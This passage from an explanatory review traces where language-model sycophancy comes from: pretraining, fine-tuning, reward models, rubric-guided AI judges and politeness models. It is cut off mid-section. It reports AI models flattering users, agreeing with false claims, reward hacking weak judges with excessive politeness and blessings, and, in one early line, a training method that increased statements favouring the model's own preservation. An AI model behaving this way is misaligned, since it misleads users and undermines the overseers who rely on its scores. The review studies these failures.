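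Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in the training comparisons, only the preferred answer contained the keyword in 41.2% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. People who labelled a sample produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's choices learned to reward the keyword itself, scoring the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of new pairs with similar content.

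Training against this reward model raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19% to 100%. Best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%. In another version without the "can you" trigger, best-of-4 sampling raised it from 45% to 82%, close to the 91% expected if an answer with the keyword always won. The method also made praise for particular brands, sexist claims and statements favouring the model's own preservation more common.

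Two further experiments separate the possible causes. Hahm and colleagues replaced their reward model with four public ones that scored the keyword lower when content was similar. The keyword still spread under best-of-N, because the answers containing it were better. The covariance formula predicts this, since it depends only on which answers score highly, not on why. When the researchers made answers with and without the keyword equally good, the keyword stopped spreading. Even a slight advantage in quality raised its share from 11% to 33%.

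The second experiment used two ordinary models in which the keyword had no link to quality. Training them against the biased reward model raised the keyword's share from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. A reward model can therefore pass on a false association to a policy that never had it, though the effect was much smaller than in the first experiment. In a separate test with best-of-N, having the biased pattern in 5% of the training comparisons was enough to produce the bias.

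Warmth could spread in the same way if a model's best answers also tend to be its warmest. But Hahm and colleagues did not test politeness or flattery, and they deliberately created the link between quality and bias. Their experiment does not show whether such links arise in normal training strongly enough to matter.

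## How much of the behaviour comes from other stages of training

An assistant can learn to flatter users before any reward model scores its answers. Developers first pretrain a base model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. They then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers, before training it on preferences. If the earlier stages produce most of the sycophancy, a better reward model would leave most of it in place.

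### Sycophancy at each checkpoint

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for this view in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested models at every stage of training. Most developers release only the finished model, but copies from each stage, called checkpoints, are also available for three open families: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion).

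The researchers ran three benchmarks on each checkpoint. In SycEval, a model answers mathematical and medical questions and then receives rebuttals, which range from a bare contradiction to an invented citation. The score is the share of rebuttals that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The second benchmark is a set of opinion questions that Perez and colleagues wrote using language models. Each question begins with a short biography in which the user states a view. The score is how often the model sides with that view, so 50% is neutral. The third benchmark, ELEPHANT, tests for social sycophancy, and the researchers averaged four of its measures.

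| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
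| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After SFT, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The average change across all nine was +0.3 points. Three of the four rises come from OLMo 3, so the effect may depend on the training recipe.

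OLMo 3 is also the main exception to the claim that SFT produces most of the behaviour. On opinion questions, its score rose from 79.6% after SFT to 93.5% in the final model. Preference training added 2.2 of those 13.9 points, and a later stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards added the other 11.7. In that kind of training, the reward normally comes from checking an answer instead of from preferences. The same kind of stage added 1.5 points in Tülu 3. The published data from the OLMo 3 stage contain prompts and rewards but no answers, so the researchers couldn't use them to look for the cause.

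The 92% figure also slightly overstates SFT's importance, because it comes from Tülu 3's opinion score, and a neutral model would score 50% on those questions. Measured from 50%, Tülu 3 had 34.8 points of excess agreement after SFT and 42.0 after preference training, so SFT accounts for 83% of the excess. In OLMo 3's final model, SFT accounts for 68%.

SFT doesn't raise every kind of sycophancy either. It raised the opinion and ELEPHANT scores in all three families, but on SycEval the base models gave way more often than the fine-tuned ones. The base models' SycEval scores are hard to interpret, though, because these models can't yet hold a conversation, so the researchers gave them a transcript ending in "Revised Answer:", which invites a change. SmolLM3 has an extra checkpoint between pretraining and SFT, and SFT raised the SycEval score from 24.5% at that checkpoint to 53.4%.

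### Softer wording, firmer challenges

Preference training made OLMo 3's answers gentler in wording but more critical in content, and these large changes are not visible in the averages. ELEPHANT includes 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other users said they had. After preference training, OLMo 3 was more likely to validate these people's feelings (from 74.0% to 87.6% of answers) and to give indirect advice (from 65.8% to 83.9%), but less likely to accept their account of the situation without challenge (from 87.7% to 70.5%).

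Indirectness in Tülu 3's advice on these posts also rose, from 67.2% to 82.8%, but the model validated the posters slightly less and accepted their framing about as often as before. In SmolLM3, both validation and indirectness fell. Preference training can therefore change tone a great deal, though not always in the same direction.

The four measures in the ELEPHANT average do not include indirectness or framing on the Reddit posts. If all seven of the study's open-ended measures count equally, preference training raises Tülu 3's average by 1.6 points instead of lowering it by 0.8, and raises OLMo 3's by 1.2 points instead of 4.0. These changes are still small compared with the effect of SFT, but the differences between the two averages show how much a single sycophancy score depends on its mix of tone and substance.

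### Where the example answers came from

The checkpoints show when sycophancy appears, but not where it came from. Frontier models wrote a sizeable portion of the SFT examples for these three families, and those frontier models had already been through preference training. If human raters favoured agreeable answers, a reward model could have learned that preference from their ratings, and a frontier model could have learned it from the reward model. A small model trained to imitate the frontier model's answers would then learn it during SFT, before its own preference training began.

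Yang and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out. As a first check, they examined the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a collection of Reddit comments. It showed weaker internal signs of sycophancy than either the SFT data or the preference data. This could mean that flattery comes from model-written text, or that Reddit users are blunt. A better test would compare copies of one base model trained on examples from different writers, including people and models with no preference training.

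Preference training may also have looked weak because it came after SFT, when the model had little room to become more agreeable. SmolLM3 sided with the user on 91.8% of opinion questions before its preference training. Under the reweighting formula for RLHF, the half-point lead that raised agreement from 40% to 64% would raise it from 92% to only 97%. The same preference data might have had a larger effect on a less agreeable model.

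The preference training in this study also differs from RLHF with a reward model. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes existing pairs of answers and makes the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. SmolLM3 used APO, a related method. The policy doesn't write new answers for a reward model to score in either method, so it has less chance to find an unusual answer that scores very highly. In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy, but the amplification that Shapira and colleagues studied may be stronger when a policy can search for high-scoring answers. Models much larger than 8 billion parameters may also respond differently.

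The researchers then looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing with a user from disagreeing, and measured how strongly samples of the data activated it. On average, SFT and preference examples activated it to a broadly similar degree. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four datasets that activated it most strongly in every model family were SFT datasets.

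This is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores. DPO trains a model on the difference between a chosen answer and a rejected one, so the average for all preference data is a poor guide to what the model learns. In all three families, the chosen answers activated the direction more than the rejected ones. The highest-scoring datasets also contained many words like "glad" and "fun", so the measure may partly reflect cheerfulness. In OLMo 3, pushing the activations along the chosen direction raised sycophancy by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale.

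The results are good evidence that the preference stage was not the main source of sycophancy in these three small models. Human preferences may still have contributed by shaping the SFT examples. Either way, a corrected reward model may have to undo behaviour that the policy learned by imitating those examples.

### Warmth training without a reward model

SFT can also make a model less accurate when the examples are meant to change only its tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to make the 3,667 responses in them warmer while keeping their meaning and factual accuracy exactly the same. They then fine-tuned two Llama models, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o on the rewritten responses, without using a reward model.

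Across four sets of questions, the warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The abstract reports a larger increase, of 10 to 30 points.

| Questions | Rise in errors (points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
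| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

In a plain-language summary with the same title, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives an example about whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models reject the idea, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" and add that it can sometimes provide relief. The user hasn't claimed anything, so the error isn't agreement with a stated belief.

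The researchers also added a personal remark to each question, such as an expression of sadness. The next table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals in each case.

| Added to the question | Gap in errors (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Any emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| A relationship with the model | 6.6 |
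| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |

Sadness widened the gap by 60%, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. A warm model may comfort a sad user instead of correcting them, but the study doesn't test why sadness widens the gap.

When users stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when users also expressed an emotion, and 6.8 points when the question contained neither a belief nor an emotion. So most of the 11-point gap looks like a general loss of accuracy, and roughly 4 points reflect a stronger tendency to agree with the user.

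Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the test conditions. The warm models scored nearly as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

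These controls make it likely that the style of the examples caused the errors, but they don't isolate politeness. The researchers' definition of warmth included validating language, so the examples may have taught the models to affirm users as well as to sound friendly. The cold style was also direct and concise, and directness may help a model correct people. A subtle loss of accuracy in the rewrites could also have contributed, and the researchers could have missed it because they manually compared only 50 rewrites with the originals.

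All five models were already finished assistants when the fine-tuning began, so they could have learned to associate warmth with agreement during earlier training. The experiment therefore does not show that warmth reduces accuracy in a model with no history of preference training. Consistent with this explanation, accuracy also tended to fall when the researchers told three of the original models to be warmer, though by a smaller amount and less consistently. Some link between warmth and error must have existed before the fine-tuning.

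This suggests that reward models could cause dishonesty indirectly. A reward model that gives extra points for warmth might make a policy less accurate even if it never scores a false statement above a true one. The policy would learn a warm style from the reward, and that style could lead it to make more errors.

### A formula for polite speech

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link between warmth and error may come from human conversation, where people often soften the truth to be kind. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, describe this trade-off mathematically. Their speaker, Ann, has to tell Bob what she thought of his poem, which deserves between zero and three hearts. She wants to inform him, to make him feel good, and to come across as a particular mix of honest and kind. The usefulness of a phrase w to her is

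U(w) = ω_inf × ln P(s | w) + ω_soc × E[V | w] + ω_pres × ln P(φ | w) − C(w)

Each ω is the weight on one goal. P(s | w) is the chance that Bob guesses the true rating s after hearing phrase w, and E[V | w] is the number of hearts he expects. P(φ | w) is the chance that he infers the mix of motives φ that Ann wants to project, where φ = 1 means purely informative and φ = 0 means purely kind. C(w) is a small penalty for longer phrases. Ann's probability of saying w is proportional to exp(αU(w)), so she favours phrases with higher utility more strongly as α grows. The RLHF formula has the same form, with the reward model's score in place of Ann's utility.

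Suppose the poem deserves one heart. A computer formalisation of *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* gives 49 participants' judgements of what "terrible" means. All 49 said it fits a zero-heart performance, 26 said it fits one heart, none said it fits two, and one said it fits three. If Bob takes words literally and starts with no idea of the rating, "It was terrible" gives him a 26 in 76 chance of guessing one heart, or 34%. For "It wasn't terrible", we count the participants who said "terrible" didn't fit, which gives him a 23 in 120 chance, or 19%.

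The table gives half the weight to informing Bob and half to kindness. It leaves out the penalty for extra words and Ann's concern for how she comes across.

| Phrase | Chance that Bob guesses one heart | Logarithm of that chance | Hearts Bob expects | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was bad | 48% | −0.74 | 0.48 | −0.13 |
| It was terrible | 34% | −1.07 | 0.38 | −0.35 |
| It wasn't terrible | 19% | −1.65 | 2.21 | 0.28 |
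| It was amazing | 2% | −4.03 | 2.79 | −0.62 |

"It wasn't terrible" has the highest utility of all the phrases Ann could choose in the experiment. It tells Bob less than "bad" does but makes him feel much better, and it misleads him less than "amazing". "Bad" would score far above "It wasn't terrible" if Ann cared only about informing him, and she would say "amazing" if she cared only about his feelings.

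It is harder to explain why Ann would say "It wasn't terrible" about a zero-heart poem, because the statement is then false. If Bob took her literally, he would never guess zero hearts, so Ann could not say it if she cared at all about informing him. But if Bob knows that people are sometimes just being nice, he still considers zero hearts possible. He can also infer what Ann cares about. "Terrible" suggests that she cares little about his feelings, and "amazing" suggests that she may be hiding the truth. "It wasn't terrible" could come from someone who cares about both his feelings and the truth, which is how Ann may want to appear.

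Yoon and colleagues tested the model with 202 participants in the United States, who chose what a speaker would say when trying to be informative, kind or both. For bad performances, participants chose phrases with "wasn't" more often when the speaker had both goals than when the speaker had only one. The full model explained 97% of the variation in the answers, compared with 92% without the term for how the speaker comes across. Only the full model reproduced participants' strong preference for phrases like "It wasn't terrible" when a speaker with both goals described a performance rated zero hearts.

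That prediction is somewhat fragile. In the formalisation, which uses a coarser set of possible motives, "terrible" and "not terrible" become indistinguishable in this case if the 49 participants' judgements are treated as exact. The original analysis allowed for uncertainty about what the words mean. The experiment still clearly shows the preference, whatever its best explanation.

The researchers also estimated the weights that best fitted people's choices:

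| Speaker's goal | Informing | Kindness | How the speaker comes across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

With both goals, making Bob expect one more heart adds 0.11 to the utility. Doubling the chance that he sees the intended mix of motives adds 0.54 × ln 2, or about 0.37. The three terms use different units, so 0.54 doesn't mean that appearances matter five times as much as kindness.

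### What the formula shows about language models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted the same weights to the choices of language models, using a scale of one to five stars. To compare the effects of different parts of training, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, with either DPO or PPO, for a total of eight combinations. They used ArmoRM as the reward model for PPO.

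The starting model had the most lasting influence. Qwen put more weight on informing the listener than Llama did, and less on how the speaker comes across, whichever data and method the researchers used. The feedback data had a smaller effect, in the expected direction. UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, led to more weight on informing, and HH-RLHF to more weight on kindness. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of preference training.

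DPO and PPO gave similar results, except for the mix of motives that the speaker projects. With PPO, all four combinations of model and data ended near 0.7, moderately on the informative side. With DPO, Qwen moved almost to 1, while Llama kept a more even balance. The otherwise similar results are some evidence that the checkpoint study's findings don't depend entirely on its use of direct methods. But the comparison was biased towards similarity, because ArmoRM's training data included parts of both feedback datasets and each method ran for only one pass through the data.

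Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model and its pretraining may matter more than the feedback data or the training method. Their design can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, because both starting models had already been trained as assistants. The lasting difference between Qwen and Llama could come from their pretraining text, their SFT examples or earlier preference training. All eight versions also had another round of SFT on the preferred answers before the preference stage, which may have reduced the differences between them.

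Pretraining can also affect the scores directly, since developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. Murthy and colleagues cite work by Christian and colleagues (2026) that traces biases in reward models' values to the pretrained models they were built from. If a bias toward agreement has the same source, new preference data alone might not remove it.

The fitted weights may also help to describe sycophancy. Murthy and colleagues proposed that a sycophantic speaker would care a lot about appearing kind but little about informing the listener or making them feel better. They found this pattern in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI when the prompt told the models to make someone feel good instead of giving informative feedback. The pattern became sharper when the models reasoned briefly before answering. Without that instruction, reasoning made the models project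 a more informative attitude. The researchers have not yet checked the pattern against models deliberately trained to be sycophantic, so it is still a hypothesis about what sycophancy looks like in these weights.

### How models' politeness differs from people's

*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* covers the same kind of scenario and includes models from before and after instruction training, the step that turns a base model into an assistant. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rank correlation between the model's choices and people's was 0.65 before instruction training and 0.66 after. For Llama-3.1-70B, it rose from 0.66 to 0.73. These large models seem to learn much of the human pattern of choices from pretraining alone.

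Smaller models barely showed the pattern. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the two models that Murthy and colleagues started from, had a correlation of only 0.17. The weights they fitted for Llama may therefore describe rather erratic choices, although they used a different rating scale and trained the model further.

When the goal was purely to inform, people would choose a plain "It was bad", but even the models that matched people best sometimes softened the bad news. The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful and harmless may cause this, but they didn't compare models with and without such training on this point.

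The researchers then let people and three large models answer in their own words. They sorted the polite language into several types, mainly language that builds rapport, such as compliments, and language that avoids imposing, such as hedges. Both people and models gave more compliments as the performance they were judging improved. But people hedged less when they had good news, while the models kept hedging. A listener could take a hedged compliment as faint praise and think too little of their own work, which is the opposite of the error flattery causes.

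A separate group of 156 people preferred the models' answers to the human ones in 66% of trials. The preference was strongest, at about 72%, when the speaker's goal was to be informative. Preferred and rejected answers had a similar mix of politeness types, so the mix doesn't explain the preference. The researchers suspect that evaluators tended to pick whichever answer sounded nicer and paid too little attention to the stated rating and goal. But the evaluators can't have ignored the rating entirely, because when they chose between an answer written for the stated rating and one written for another, they picked the matching answer 71% of the time for human answers and 76% for the models'.

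## AI judges told to reward empathy and support

A trained reward model learns what to reward from thousands of comparisons, so developers can't simply read its preferences. An AI judge gets some of its preferences from a written rubric, which developers can read and edit, and the rest from its own training. The rubric doesn't always override the preferences from training. When Gaebler and colleagues had language models rank answers using a document that discourages sycophancy, the models still rewarded sycophancy.

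Rubrics also create a new way to reward flattery by accident. A developer who wants a kind assistant may tell an AI judge to reward "supportive" answers, and the judge could reasonably treat agreement as supportive and correction as unsupportive.

### Twenty values and forty rubrics

In their second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether such rubrics make a policy more sycophantic. They started with 3,602 entries from a catalogue of values that AI models had expressed in about 308,000 real conversations, and narrowed them down in two stages.

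First, Claude 4 Sonnet rated each value out of 5 for how likely a judge that gave it too much weight would be to make a policy sycophantic. It rated 2,072 values at least 3, including helpfulness and efficiency, so this stage removed fewer than half. The researchers then kept the 200 that best combined a high rating with frequent use. Second, Claude read 20 scenarios, each with a sycophantic answer and an appropriate one, and predicted which answer a judge that strongly prioritised each value would choose. For each of the 20 values finally selected, Claude predicted the sycophantic answer in 17 or 18 scenarios. These values include empathy, supportiveness, courtesy and mentorship.

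Claude Opus then wrote the grading rubrics, with instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. Each value had one rubric that emphasised it and one that suppressed it by rewarding its opposite. The table paraphrases three pairs.

| Value | Emphasised rubric rewards | Suppressed rubric rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Supportiveness | Validating the user's views and not expressing doubt | Expressing doubt and challenging the user when warranted |
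| Courtesy | Warmth, and never contradicting the user | Blunt corrections, even if they cause discomfort |
| Social harmony | Avoiding contentious corrections, even of factual errors | Correcting errors, even if this causes friction |

A supportive teacher can tell a student that an answer is wrong, but the supportiveness rubric lowers the score for this. The rubric links support to agreement because of how Claude Opus spelled out what supportiveness means.

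### What the rubrics did to the policy

The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each of the 40 rubrics and another on a neutral one. For each prompt, the copy wrote eight answers, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, scored them from 1 to 5 against the rubric. After 1,000 training steps, they gave every copy the same test messages and measured how often it failed to challenge a claim that needed correction.

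| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value emphasised (average of 20) | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed (average of 20) | 36.93% |

Emphasised rubrics therefore produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressed ones. About two-thirds of that gap comes from the emphasised copies rising above the neutral one, and the rest from the suppressed copies falling below it. A developer who added a supportive rubric to a neutral setup would see an increase of only about 2 points.

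The effect is small but consistent. The emphasised copy was more sycophantic in all 20 pairs, which would happen about once in a million times if the rubrics made no difference. The gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, when training stopped, so longer training might have widened it further.

The supportiveness rubric produced the largest gap, 5.98 points, compared with 3.73 for the user compliance rubric, which rewards never disagreeing. Suppressing empathy didn't make the policy less sycophantic than the neutral copy, and emphasising mentorship didn't make it more sycophantic. Each rubric had only one training run, so these differences between individual values could easily be noise.

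The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to produce the effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly sampled values, the gap went in both directions. Emphasising self-expression increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising realistic expectations or clinical precision reduced it. The self-expression rubric rewards making users feel validated, and the realistic-expectations rubric penalises leaving unrealistic assumptions uncorrected. The experiment is good evidence that a rubric's wording can make a policy more or less sycophantic, but it doesn't show how often ordinary rubrics do so.

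It also tested only one small model and one training method. Most of the selected rubrics covered little besides the value itself, whereas a company's rubric might include supportiveness among a dozen other criteria. The extra criteria would probably weaken the effect, though a larger model trained for longer might learn it more thoroughly.

### Politeness that no rubric asked for

A policy can learn excessive politeness even when the rubric doesn't mention politeness. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. Another copy of the model judged whether each prediction meant the same as the person's real reply and whether it included all the same information.

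The judge's scores rose steadily, to about 1.8 out of 2 when the policy reasoned before replying and 1.4 when it didn't. But the replies became less human. The policy wrote long, excessively polite messages that repeated details of the conversation and repeatedly affirmed the other speaker. Two people compared 100 of its replies with the real ones and never preferred the policy's, with or without reasoning. Before training, the same model had won 36.5% of these comparisons.

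The researchers had checked the judge beforehand on 100 ordinary samples, where its scores correlated reasonably well (above 0.5) with those of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. A judge can therefore appear reliable on ordinary answers and still fail on answers from a policy trained to maximise its scores. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of the tricks, but the policy found others.

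These exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. Gandhi and colleagues didn't train a policy against Claude because of the cost, so the result shows only that exploits learned on a weak judge transfer poorly to a strong one. A policy trained against Claude might have found different exploits. The study also doesn't measure how much politeness itself raised the score. Polite affirmations may have helped mainly by making replies longer or by repeating information the judge was checking for.

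In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues isolated the effect of tone in a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B with an AI judge and added 0.5 to the score whenever an answer contained a blessing, such as good wishes for the user. On health questions, the model began exploiting this bonus within the first 100 steps. Training without the bonus raised the model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus raised it only to 43.2.

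The same bonus had no visible effect when the policy was learning to follow detailed instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that blessings are so rare in such answers that the policy didn't encounter the bonus during training. This fits the reweighting formula for RLHF, in which training can amplify only what the policy already sometimes writes. Because the bonus was artificial, the experiment shows how a policy responds to a judge that rewards blessings, but not whether real judges reward them.

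### How far tone moves a judge

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CALM, a benchmark of 12 judge biases that includes a direct test of emotional tone. Six AI judges from 2024 compared two answers to a mathematics or science question. GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote one answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and the judges compared the pair again. The table shows how often the verdict changed, as a range across the six judges.

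| New tone | Better answer rewritten | Worse answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 20–39% | 2–13% |
| Sad | 34–74% | 2–9% |
| Angry | 36–76% | 1–8% |
| Fearful | 36–76% | 1–8% |

These judges marked emotional answers down, even cheerful ones, since verdicts changed mostly when the better answer was made emotional. If the judges had liked cheerfulness, a cheerful tone would often have made the worse answer win. This is evidence against the idea that AI judges simply prefer warm answers, at least on technical questions, where exuberance can seem out of place. A courteous tone is also milder than any of the four tested.

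Some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable. CALM's worse answers were meant to be as correct as the better ones but less clear and coherent. An emotional rewrite could make the better answer less clear and remove its only advantage.

One published example is harder to defend because Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose between answers based on tone and missed a factual error. The question was whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Claude first preferred a formal answer to a slangy one, then switched when the formal answer was reworded in an angry tone, because the tone might put users off. Both versions of the formal answer wrongly place "laughter" after "litter" in the alphabet, yet Claude treated both as accurate.

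*Toward robust LLM-based judges*, a 2026 study by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, introduces another benchmark of 12 bias types. It tests AI judges and reward models on the same pairs of answers. To test for bias towards emotional tone ("sentiment") and sycophancy, a language model weakened or removed the feature in the better answer and added it to the worse one. The score is the share of correct verdicts that became wrong after these edits, so lower is better.

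| Judge | Sentiment | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 3.0% | 11.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| o4-mini | 8.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.6% | 26.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.3% | 39.7% |
| Prometheus-7B (trained as a judge) | 51.4% | 45.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 4.7% | 13.7% |

Sycophancy, meaning agreement and flattery, overturned more verdicts than emotional tone did for 16 of the 18 judges and reward models tested. The best reward models were about as vulnerable as strong AI judges. Prometheus, a small model trained specifically to judge, was still vulnerable.

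The low sentiment figures don't contradict CALM. This benchmark adds emotion only to the worse answer, so it can detect a judge that rewards emotion but not one that punishes it. CALM's figures for the same situation were also low. The new figures may be too low, because Zhou and colleagues discarded any edited pair on which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer agreed with the human verdict. This removed edits that had spoiled the comparison, but probably also some pairs where tone was most misleading.

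In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) reran nine of CALM's tests on newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. When the better answer was written in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The AI judges from 2026 were less biased overall than the decision models. But decision models cost 37 times less to run, which will tempt developers to use them when a training run needs millions of verdicts.

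AI judges can also weigh warmth differently from people even when everyone agrees which answer is warmer. In one example from *JudgeProfile* (2026), 15 of 21 AI judges preferred the warmer of two answers, while four of seven people preferred the more direct one. This is only an illustration, because it covers a single pair of answers and the warmer one was also more detailed.

### Judges that reason first

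Zhou and colleagues conclude from the strong results of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini that reasoning before giving a verdict helps judges resist bias. But Kimi-K2, which doesn't reason first, had almost the same overall error as o4-mini (12.4% against 12.3%) and was the least affected by emotional tone. The reasoning models may have done well simply because they are more capable than most of the others.

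Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, avoid this problem by switching reasoning on and off in the same small Qwen3 models. When they added misleading cues, the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict about 91% of the time with reasoning and about 85% without. The cues included length, order and claimed popularity, but not tone. Reasoning probably helps against tone too, but nobody has shown this with an equally well-controlled comparison.

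Reasoning doesn't make a judge safe to train against. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a 2026 study, trained policies against judges with 1.7 billion parameters and checked the results with a much larger judge. Policies trained against judges that didn't reason got much worse while their scores from those judges rose. Reasoning judges produced better policies at first, but these also got worse as training continued.

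A specific rubric can help more than reasoning. In Jayarao and colleagues' study, a detailed rubric raised the larger Qwen3 judge's accuracy on safety questions from 84% to 95%, while reasoning raised it only to 88%. The rubric specified what a good refusal contains and which mistakes should lower the score.

### Two rubrics for a weak essay

Suppose a student's essay argues that the Great Fire of London caused the city's Great Plague. The fire scenes are vivid, but the plague struck in 1665, a year before the fire. A developer wants an assistant that gives kind feedback, and writes this rubric:

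> Rate the feedback from 1 to 5 for supportiveness. The best feedback encourages the student, affirms their ideas and builds their confidence. Give a lower score to feedback that is critical or discouraging.

Each sentence sounds reasonable, but a judge that follows them has no reason to reward mentioning the dates. A better rubric scores three things separately, each from 0 to 2:

| Criterion | What earns 2 points |
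|---|---|
| Accuracy | Identifies the error in the dates, adds no false claims, and praises only real strengths |
| Usefulness | Tells the student what to change first and how |
| Tone | Is respectful and encouraging, whether or not it agrees with the student |

Feedback that misses the error gets 0 for accuracy. The total is then

3 × (accuracy + usefulness) + tone, or 0 if accuracy is 0

Tone can add at most 2 points, while each point of accuracy or usefulness adds 3, so kind wording can never make up for losing a point of either. Tone still decides between two corrections that are equally accurate and useful. The next table gives invented scores for three pieces of feedback.

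| Feedback | First rubric | Accuracy | Usefulness | Tone | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A vivid and convincing essay. Be proud of it!" | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "Wrong. The plague came first. Write about how the fire changed the city's buildings instead." | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| "Your fire scenes are vivid. The plague came first, though, so try writing about how the fire changed the city's buildings." | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

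The formula works only if the judge detects the error. Otherwise, the judge may give the flattering feedback full marks for accuracy. Scoring each criterion in a separate request doesn't guarantee an honest score either, since Gandhi and colleagues did that and their policy still exploited the judge. It is safer to include the facts the judge needs in the rubric, which for this essay are only two dates. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests, adding a reference answer from a stronger model raised the larger judge's accuracy on difficult chat questions from 60% to 70%.

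## Negotiation and counselling, where politeness and results can be scored separately

A program can measure the result of a negotiation without analysing the conversation. A buyer with a budget of $56 who pays $30 has saved $26, however polite or rude the messages were. Researchers can count polite phrases separately and check whether politeness correlates with better results.

Politeness and results should also be separable in counselling, because a client can like a counsellor and still not get better. But recovery is slow and hard to measure, so recent studies of AI counsellors rate the conversation instead. These ratings can still separate comfort from substance, but someone has to read and judge the replies.

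### Courtesy under a reward that ignores it

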